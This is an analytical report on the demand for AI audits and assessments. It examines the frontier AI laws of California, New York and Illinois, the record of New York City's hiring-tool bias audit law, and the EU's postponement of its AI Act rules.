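California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that share a core template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 calculations. They place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

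These thresholds exclude nearly every company that uses AI. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a firm that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. A bank with a customer-service chatbot therefore has no duty under these laws to buy anything. An independent start-up could also train a very large model and avoid the heaviest duties until its revenue grew enough to meet the threshold.

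California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both require a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new frontier model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone to make a biological weapon. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

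The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks, and the transparency report must state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could report that. The disclosure rule therefore doesn't require any purchases, though it may lead to some, because reporting no outside evaluation might embarrass the company.

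The state laws give a developer's voluntary commitments some legal force, because a large frontier developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework. If the framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model, the developer could be fined up to a million dollars for skipping a test. But it can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

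### Does New York require an audit?

The RAISE Act about to take effect in New York does not require audits, although some reports suggest it does. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the bill's requirements, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* mentions audit obligations under the law.

The confusion probably comes from the original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which required every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. A later amendment removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a further set of changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Those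 changes, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the previous text. The new text contains no duty to have an audit and no fine for going without one.

Commentary still repeats other details of the original bill. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, lists New York's threshold as $100 million in computing costs and its definition of a catastrophe as harm to 100 people. Both figures were in the 2025 bill, but neither is in the final law.

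New York may yet adopt an audit requirement. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, who introduced the original bill, proposed a new one, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026). It would require an annual outside report on whether the developer had followed its framework, and from 2029 only state-accredited verifiers could write these reports. But in July Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* still found no equivalent to Illinois's audit duty in New York or California law.

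| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (framework and audit: January 1, 2028) |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

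### What the Illinois audit involves

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. A company that crosses the thresholds for a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the requirement applies. The Act sets no deadline for completing the audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

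The audit covers only section 10 of the Act, which sets rules on the safety framework, transparency reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk. Section 10 also requires the developer to send the state regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally. The auditor needn't examine the rules on incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

Section 10 requires developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them, so the auditor has to look at more than the frameworks themselves. If a developer promises in its framework to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, the auditor has to find out whether it did. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge their quality. How much the auditor has to check therefore depends on how precisely the developer wrote its framework. An auditor might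 buy software to compare test records with specific promises, but vague promises would leave little to check.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", and must describe and explain any material deviations. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the managers responsible for compliance have real authority. The report must set out the audit's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

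An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A large accounting firm could meet this requirement by bringing in a few specialists. Illinois has no licensing scheme for these auditors, though the new New York bill includes one. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a term from financial auditing that has no settled equivalent for frontier AI. A firm that wants to build software for these audits will have to guess what auditors will agree to check.

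The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. A toolmaker that has accepted investment from a developer therefore can't audit that developer, though it could sell software to the developer's auditor. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm with a large consulting contract from a developer could also audit it.

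The developer must give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it can impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to work on its premises or forbidding the copying and removal of material. An online service that uploads a developer's records to the supplier's servers would probably break such rules, so auditors are likely to need software that runs inside the developer's systems.

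Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Toolmakers could learn from the published reports which methods auditors use, if enough of the methods section is left unredacted.

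A developer may be able to follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules if the state designates that standard as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois, unlike California and New York, will accept a federal standard only if it requires independent audits. Developers therefore could not use this option to avoid buying audits.

### Which duties can a company meet with its own tools?

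None of these laws requires anyone to buy a safety tool. The table lists what a toolmaker might nevertheless hope to sell.

| Duty | Must an outsider do it? | What a toolmaker might sell |
|---|---|---|
| EU assessment of systems for hiring, education and most other listed uses | No | Testing and monitoring software, in competition with in-house and free tools |
| EU assessment of biometric systems | Yes, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Test software for the notified body or the provider |
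| EU assessment of AI in regulated products | Depends on the product law | Test software, where the procedure includes testing the AI |
| EU code of practice: evaluation of the most capable models | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | Evaluation software for outside testers |
| State safety frameworks and transparency reports | No | Software for testing models and keeping records |
| Illinois annual audit | Yes | Software for checking records and controls on the developer's premises |

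An annual audit may still influence what a developer buys for itself. It gives the company a reason to keep orderly records of its tests, and buying a record-keeping system may be cheaper than building one. But such products are hard to sell to frontier developers, which employ some of the world's best software engineers and have AI models that can write much of the code.

### How large is the demand in Illinois?

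There is no official count of large frontier developers yet, and any unofficial count is an estimate because developers seldom reveal how much computing power they used. Companies must start filing disclosure statements with New York and Illinois in January 2027, and both states will publish lists of those that file.

Five companies almost certainly meet both thresholds: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft easily pass the revenue test and may well pass the computing test. Some Chinese companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, could also qualify if they offer large enough models in Illinois. A reasonable estimate is that five to ten companies qualify, with seven as a middle figure.

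The price is harder to estimate, since the first compulsory audits are more than a year away, but the staffing of existing arrangements offers some guidance. Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI for four months amount to two person-years of work, and METR's six at Anthropic would amount to six over a full year. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, including overheads, the two arrangements would cost $1 million and $3 million. The smallest annual contribution under the proposed AI Assessment Fund, about $10 million, can serve as a high estimate.

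If tools receive 5% or 25% of the audit fee, as in the first section's worked example, the annual totals for the whole market are:

| Estimate | Companies × cost per audit | Spending on audits | Spending on tools at 5% | Spending on tools at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 × $1 million | $5 million | $0.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Middle | 7 × $3 million | $21 million | $1.05 million | $5.25 million |
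| High | 10 × $10 million | $100 million | $5 million | $25 million |

Spending at the middle estimate would pay for 42 full-time auditors, a meaningful addition to a field with a few hundred specialists, but it would not support many toolmakers. Three rivals splitting $5.25 million equally would each receive $1.75 million a year, enough for three or four people at the same $500,000 each. Spending at the low estimate might not support even one company.

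These figures could be too high, because checking compliance with a framework may take less work than investigating a model from inside the company. They could also be too low if auditors decide they can't verify a developer's claims without running their own tests. Anthropic expects to spend an average of $200 million a year on its partnership with Accenture under non-binding plans, which is twice even the high estimate of what Illinois is likely to compel.

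The EU's rules cover many more companies, but the required checks cost much less. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verifying an average high-risk system, worth about 170,000 euros, would cost its supplier between 3,000 and 7,500 euros. If 1,000 biometric systems needed outside assessment at 7,500 euros each, the total would be 7.5 million euros. A toolmaker could earn a living by selling inexpensive software to many assessors and providers, but there would be little money for difficult research.

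The Illinois market also depends on developers preferring an audit to a fine. A developer that isn't audited faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, a third of the middle estimate of an audit's price. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each, and the attorney general might treat the resulting failure to publish an audit report as a separate violation. Even the larger fine is a small expense for companies of this size, so the publicity around a lawsuit may worry them more.

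## When an audit is required by law, do companies buy it?

Many companies don't buy the audits the law requires, especially if they can decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. The best evidence comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. It was the first law in the world to make companies hire independent auditors for commercial AI systems.

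New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers who use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Before using such a tool, employers must make sure it has had a "bias audit", according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law defines this as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor, who tests whether the tool favours applicants of one sex or race over others. Employers must publish a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants that they use the tool. The law doesn't require them to stop using a tool found to be biased. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

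### 391 employers and 18 audit reports

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students at Cornell University to look for these documents as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then verified the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed any documents.

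They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. Eleven had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report, also about 5%.

The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. They also included employers they already knew had published an audit, which would tend to raise the rate. But the law was only a few months old, and some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

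The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers may also have put their reports somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation because they don't know whether the employer had to publish one.

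Published reports also undercount sales, though nobody knows by how much. Several auditors told interviewers on a companion project that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours, but had found only 44 reports by early November 2024, some of them from software vendors rather than employers. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. *Auditing the Audits*, their paper, contrasts this with an industry estimate that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, since not all such software ranks or rejects people and not all of the companies hire in New York.

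The figures on repeat business matter more to a supplier. A search for 2024 successors to the 25 reports from 2023 found only 13. The real renewal rate may be higher because reports are hard to find. An employer that stopped using its tool also had no need for a second audit. Even so, a supplier that expected every client to return each year would have badly overestimated demand.

### Deciding that the law doesn't apply

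New York City's Local Law 144 covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's final rules, issued in April 2023, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally important factors needs no audit. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit. Outsiders can't easily check how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

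ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several clients of one lawyer were preparing to buy audits but put them aside once the final rules changed a definition. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it is useful because it covers the same companies before and after the change. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. Those who knew how the law was drafted blamed the narrow definition on lobbying by AI vendors and large employers.

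Employers could also comply by giving up the tools. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes others that did the same, although the city had not taken action against anyone. Those decisions may have protected some applicants from biased software, but auditors earned nothing from them.

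Employers that bought an audit had a reason to hide a bad result, since publishing it could give evidence to a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine for one continuing violation of the New York law is $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. The settlement they cite was smaller than that theoretical maximum, but it was a real payment. iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants, agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000.

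How often employers withheld reports is unclear. Only nine of the 386 results that Wright and colleagues collected fell below the level that American regulators commonly treat as a warning sign of discrimination, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall below it. One employer had also taken down a report with two results below that level. But in the larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one such result, so some employers did publish unfavorable audits.

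### The city checked only the employers that had published

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mostly on complaints to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited this enforcement and judged it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

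The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how employers posted the results. Nobody has tested these in a formal case, so some may not be violations. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain if employers feared tougher enforcement, but their figures match DLA Piper's.

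All 32 companies in the review came from researchers' lists of organisations that had already published audits. The review could therefore catch a bad audit but not an employer that had never bought one, which in effect let employers avoid scrutiny by publishing nothing.

Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, including one to monitor whether employers renew their audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, citing limited resources and saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because a department that doesn't look for missing audits is unlikely to find them.

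Enforcement may now be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, and WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. If many more audits appear in 2027 without a change in the law's wording, that would suggest weak enforcement was a large part of the reason there were fewer before.

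### What happened to the audit firms

The law did bring some firms into the market. Gerchick and colleagues found that 11 auditors had produced the 44 reports, and that three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, had produced more than half. The management consultancies that offered AI audits under other laws were not doing audits under this one when Groves and colleagues carried out their interviews, between July 2023 and January 2024.

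There probably wasn't much money to attract auditors. At an assumed $20,000 per report, 44 reports would have brought in $880,000 over 16 months, or an average of $80,000 per auditor. Unpublished audits would add to that. But several employers that used tools from the vendor HireVue seem to have posted results from the same analysis. The rules can allow this because employers may pool their data. If one analysis serves four employers, the auditor may not be able to charge four full fees.

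Audits were also hard to sell. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients first asked whether an audit was a good use of resources. The vendor often held the necessary data, but the law placed duties only on the employer, so auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and called it independent.

Many firms instead earned money by preparing clients for audits, organising their data, training their staff or advising them on other AI laws. Two interviewees found this work more lucrative than the audit, which a client might need only once or at most yearly. Groves and colleagues conclude that in many cases such services were becoming the main business. Several interviewees said the law encouraged companies to adopt responsible AI practices more broadly, which created openings for this kind of work.

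At least one firm built a tool to automate the law's tests. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe ITACA_144, software from their company Eticas.ai, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Because the law requires a fixed list of calculations, such a product is fairly easy to design, but also easy for rivals to copy. With so few employers buying audits, there can't have been many customers.

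### Who buys an audit without a legal duty?

Five of the first 19 audits that Groves and colleagues found came from hiring-software vendors, which the law doesn't cover. A vendor can use an audit to reassure employers who are choosing between products. Tomei and colleagues expected this commercial demand. It might continue if New York repealed the law, although many of the vendors' customers would have less reason to ask for an audit.

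Financial auditing provides a cleaner test, because Britain removed a legal requirement that companies were already meeting. Small private companies could go without a statutory audit if their turnover was below £1 million, and in 2004 the government raised that limit to £5.6 million. Some newly exempt companies dropped the audit and others kept paying for it.

Lennox and Pittman (2011), in *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits*, used this change to study what lenders learn from a voluntary audit. They looked at companies that were audited both before and after the exemption. The audits therefore provided roughly the same assurance in both periods, but the later ones were voluntary. Lennox and Pittman found that these companies' credit ratings improved, while the ratings of companies that gave up the audit fell.

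Their explanation is that when every company must have an audit, a lender learns nothing from the fact that a particular company has one. Once companies can refuse, those with sound finances have a reason to keep paying for audits, and a refusal looks suspicious. A company that drops its audit also loses the assurance the audit provided, so its lower rating reflects both the suspicion and the lost assurance. Companies that kept the audit may have differed in other ways, such as planning to borrow more, so it is difficult to attribute the whole change in ratings to the signal sent by keeping or dropping an audit.

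This is only somewhat encouraging for sellers of AI audits. A small British company benefits from an audit if a better credit rating makes borrowing cheaper or easier, and lenders already know how to read the audit report. An AI developer would need customers, insurers or investors who understood its audit report and offered better terms because of it. They have little reason to reward a developer for reducing the risk of harm to strangers, so voluntary demand would probably be weakest for audits of the catastrophic risks that frontier AI laws address.

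### What turns a duty into a purchase?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), which draws on the same interviews as Groves and colleagues, says Local Law 144 "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of independent auditing. It recommends clear definitions of the systems covered, substantial penalties, and regulators with the staff and legal powers to inspect companies. It warns that companies may otherwise treat a fine as a cost of doing business or wait to see whether anyone enforces the law.

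A simple calculation shows how these conditions interact. Suppose that an employer cares only about money. It will buy and publish an audit if

s × p × F > C + L

where s is the chance that the law covers its tool, p is the chance that the regulator catches it without an audit if the law does apply, F is the fine, C is the audit fee and L is the expected legal cost of publishing the result.

The maximum New York fine for a year is $547,500, and the audit fee is again assumed to be $20,000. If the law clearly applies and publication carries no legal risk, the employer should buy the audit if it sees more than a 3.7% chance of getting caught. A 10% risk that the published report leads to a $1 million discrimination case raises the expected cost of complying to $120,000, so the chance of getting caught has to exceed 22%. If the employer also thinks there is only a 50% chance that the law covers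 its tool, that threshold doubles to 44%.

The New York fine was therefore large enough on paper. But because the city wasn't looking for missing audits, the risk to an employer that hadn't published one was probably far below even the 3.7% figure, and doubling the fine would have achieved little. Companies don't decide only by weighing the fine against the risk, though. Some comply because their lawyers are cautious or because they want a good reputation, which probably explains many of the reports that did appear.

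The calculation also leaves out the option of giving up the tool. If an automated hiring tool saves an employer $15,000 a year, the employer won't pay $20,000 to keep it, however well the city enforces the law. A mandate can create lasting demand for audits only if the audited activity is worth more to the company than the cost of complying.

### Would the Illinois law do better?

The Illinois audit requirement for large frontier developers defines its scope much better than New York City's, which depends on how much weight someone gives to a model's output. Illinois covers a developer based on its revenue and the computing power it used for training. Computing power isn't public, so a company near the threshold could still claim to be below it, but Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX would have little basis for disputing that they are covered.

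Five to ten famous companies are also much easier to watch than thousands of employers. A journalist could check the whole market in an afternoon using the state's list of developers and their published audit reports. This is a strong reason not to apply New York's 5% to Illinois, and it makes the 90% compliance rate in the first section's worked example look reasonable, perhaps even low.

The law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a missing report in the summer of 2028 won't prove that a developer has broken the law. The developer could say that its auditor is still working. The state could resolve this by asking each developer when it appointed its auditor and when it expects the report.

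The fine is a weaker reason to buy an audit. Suppose a developer skipped three yearly audits and the state fined it the maximum for a single violation each time. It would pay $7 million in fines (1 + 3 + 3), while the audits would cost $9 million at the previous section's middle estimate. At the low estimate of $1 million per audit, they would cost $3 million, which is $4 million less than the fines.

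Reputation will probably matter more than these sums, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already given outside evaluators access without any legal duty to do so. The developers most likely to test the law are those that care less about their reputation for safety, or that do little business in Illinois and could withdraw their models from the state.

Publishing an audit creates legal risk in Illinois too, because an audit finding that a developer didn't follow its own safety framework gives the attorney general grounds for a fine. A New York employer can respond to such risk by deciding that the law doesn't cover it. A large frontier developer can't plausibly do that, but it can make its framework vaguer, which would reduce demand for tools rather than for audits.

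Having few companies to oversee does not guarantee that a regulator will review their reports well. New York's department had only 32 companies to review and still missed most of the possible violations that the Comptroller's staff found. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller blamed this partly on the department's failure to consult the city's technology office. Illinois will need people who can tell a thorough frontier audit from a superficial one, and they will be scarce and expensive.

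New York's experience is a closer guide to the EU's AI Act. A company that sells software for sorting job applications could conclude that its product isn't high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural task, much as New York employers concluded that their tools didn't substantially assist a decision. The EU's register of such systems would at least give regulators a list of companies to question. Whether this produces more buyers than in New York will depend on how many of those companies regulators question.

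## Can a legal requirement be delayed or withdrawn?

A legislature can postpone a legal requirement days before it takes effect, as the EU did in 2026. Its rules for the high-risk AI uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and biometrics, were due to start on August 2. On July 27, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved the start to December 2, 2027. It also moved the start for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

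A delay like this can be expensive for a supplier that prepared on time. If a testing firm had hired ten specialists for August 2026 at 100,000 euros a year each, keeping them for another 16 months would cost about 1.3 million euros. The Commission estimated in 2021 that verifying one system would cost up to 7,500 euros. At that price, the firm would have to assess 178 systems to bring in that much revenue. A start-up that raised 18 months of funding in January 2026 would run out of money about five months before its customers had to comply.

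### Why the EU postponed the rules

According to the regulation, the start was delayed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that supervise the system were late, and starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and a second that August. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The rest were still in development.

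Member states were late too. They had until August 2, 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most of them behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany's implementing law cleared the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* (2026).

This held up the assessment firms directly, because a firm can't become a notified body until its country has an authority to designate it. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, told Euronews that "the system cannot fully function" until the national structures exist (Armangau, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*).

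Late standards may not be a good reason to postpone a law, because companies don't have to use harmonised standards. The British assessment firm BSI (2026) pointed this out when it advised the EU not to tie the rules to them. A provider of hiring software could have checked its product against the text of the Act, but it would have had to decide for itself what level of accuracy or robustness was enough, and might have had to redo the work once the standards appeared.

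The case for delay was stronger for biometric systems because, without the missing standards, every provider needed an assessment by a notified body, and hardly any organizations could act as one. If 200 companies needed an assessment and two notified bodies could each complete 20 a year, the last company would wait five years.

The Commission estimated that changing the timeline would save businesses between 68 million and 204 million euros, according to a March 2026 briefing for European Union legislators. Much of that money would have paid for companies' own staff, but assessors and toolmakers were expecting some of it as income.

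### A start date that nobody could predict

The Commission originally proposed a more complicated delay. The rules would have taken effect a fixed time after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or on a final date if they never were.

| | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | 6 months after the Commission's confirmation, or December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
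| AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after the Commission's confirmation, or August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |

Under the proposal, a supplier might have had only six months' notice before its market opened, which is too little time to hire and train assessors. The German AI Association, which broadly welcomed the amendment, complained that companies could not plan around such a date. BSI, which was already spending money on AI expertise, also asked for fixed dates. It warned that uncertainty would discourage investment and leave too few notified bodies when the rules applied.

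Others wanted the deadlines linked to standards. SME United, which represents small businesses, thought the link necessary because its members depend on standards and official guidance. Connect Europe and GSMA, two telecommunications groups, asked for a full year between the standards becoming available and the rules applying. *Digital Omnibus*, from the European Economic and Social Committee (an EU advisory body), recommends that the deadlines also depend on the capacity of notified bodies.

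That last idea would have written a vicious circle into the law. An assessment firm has to pay for AI specialists, new procedures and an application for designation before it can earn anything, so it waits until it is confident that customers are coming. If legislators then postpone the rules because there are too few assessors, the customers don't come, the firms that waited were right to do so, and more firms will wait next time.

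The fixed dates in the final law at least give everyone the same deadlines. But the uncertainty had already lasted eight months, because the European Parliament (2026) didn't adopt its position until June 16, less than seven weeks before the original start date.

Two firms had still obtained accreditation to assess biometric AI. In March 2026 the Dutch Accreditation Council accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess three kinds of biometric AI system, including remote identification and emotion recognition (DEKRA, 2026). DEKRA described itself as the first company with this accreditation and urged manufacturers to get certified before August. BSI said it received a temporary accreditation for the same kinds of system two weeks later. An accredited firm becomes a notified body only once a national authority designates it.

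DEKRA and BSI are large companies with plenty of other work, so they can enter the market before demand arrives. A small firm that sold only AI assessments would have found the same delay much harder to survive.

The shortage of notified bodies, which assess AI systems, explains only part of the postponement. Providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas assess themselves, so the shortage can't have been a reason to delay the rules for them. Governments also caused part of the shortage by failing to set up the authorities that designate notified bodies, a problem that more investment by testing firms would not have fixed.

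### Some of the demand will never arrive

The postponement also permanently exempts some AI systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start can stay there without an assessment unless its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. If providers launch 50 high-risk systems a month, a 16-month delay adds 800 exempt systems. Many will eventually lose the exemption because companies revise software often. But providers now have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to keep later changes small.

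The amendment also narrowed the rules. AI in a regulated product can count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The new text excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or user assistance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference, with no risk to health, no longer makes its AI high-risk. More cuts may follow, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that providers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

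The AI Act's main rules no longer apply to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, and these are meant to apply by August 2, 2028. A company that designed AI safety software around the AI Act may be able to adapt it, but won't know how much work that involves until the Commission writes the new requirements.

Testing firms had opposed a broader version of this change. In March 2026, DEKRA, the TÜV-Verband (which represents German testing companies) and seven other organisations signed *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), an open letter against moving high-risk products out of the main rules. They warned that each sector would need new requirements, with no guarantee of when or whether these would arrive. The testing companies had a commercial interest, but the signatories also included the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.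 The dispute continues because Bitkom, a German technology industry association, wants medical devices and radio equipment to be treated the same way as machinery.

The final law keeps provisions important to suppliers, under which notified bodies examine and test the data behind AI in regulated products. The Commission's draft would have removed them, and BSI objected that bias and gaps in the data could then go unnoticed. For the eight months between the draft and the final law, a company developing data-testing software for notified bodies couldn't know whether they would still need it.

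The EU could postpone the rules again. The final law has fixed dates, and according to its preamble, the Commission should have the supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. But legislators could still pass another amendment, and most of the standards still don't exist. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the first delay urgent because standards wouldn't be ready, and it could make the same case in late 2027. A supplier should probably allow for at least a one-in-four chance of a second postponement.

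### The shortage of medical device assessors

The EU has previously postponed a requirement more than once, in its Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. The regulation tightened the rules for devices and made notified bodies qualify again under stricter conditions. *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR* (Brennan, 2019) reports that DEKRA became only the third body to qualify in August 2019, nine months before the regulation was due to apply in May 2020. The industry group MedTech Europe counted 40 that had submitted complete applications.

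The EU delayed the start of its Medical Device Regulation by a year because of the pandemic, and let many devices with certificates under the old law stay on sale until May 2024. By January 2023 there were 36 notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, but they were far behind. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received only 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission's January 2023 proposal for another extension. Hospitals risked losing devices they relied on, so the EU moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

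The number of assessors had grown twelvefold in three and a half years, but there still weren't enough. Each assessor had to learn the new rules while manufacturers were learning to write applications that met them. AI assessors may well have the same slow start after 2027, although they should face a shorter queue because most high-risk AI doesn't need a notified body.

The medical device delay did assessors little harm because they had more paying customers than they could handle. The AI delay, however, came before most assessors had any customers. A backlog can help toolmakers, since an assessor with thousands of waiting applications will pay for software that speeds up its work.

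Unlike the AI amendment, the 2023 extension also generally required a manufacturer to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with one by that September. Manufacturers got more time to finish the assessment but not to start it, so assessors continued to receive income. The EU could have asked biometric AI providers to sign up with a notified body by mid-2027, once enough countries had designated some. That would have helped to sustain demand for assessors during the delay.

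### Can Washington cancel the Illinois audit?

In the United States, Congress can also override a state audit requirement. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision that July.

President Trump then tried an executive order. In December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. He also called for a federal law to replace the state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and this one didn't stop states from passing new ones. New York finished amending its RAISE Act three months later, and Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026.

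Illinois officials can accept a federal standard in place of the state's rules only if it includes independent audits, which protects suppliers from a lenient decision by those officials. But this condition doesn't bind Congress, which could replace the state's rules with a federal law that requires no audits. Congress could also require audits nationwide, which would make demand more secure.

A state can delay its own AI law without federal pressure. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies using AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to assess its effects every year. Companies could do these assessments themselves, so the law was likely to create some demand for tools but little for outside auditors. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed it to June 30, 2026. Vendors that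 had expected sales in February faced a delay of at least five months.

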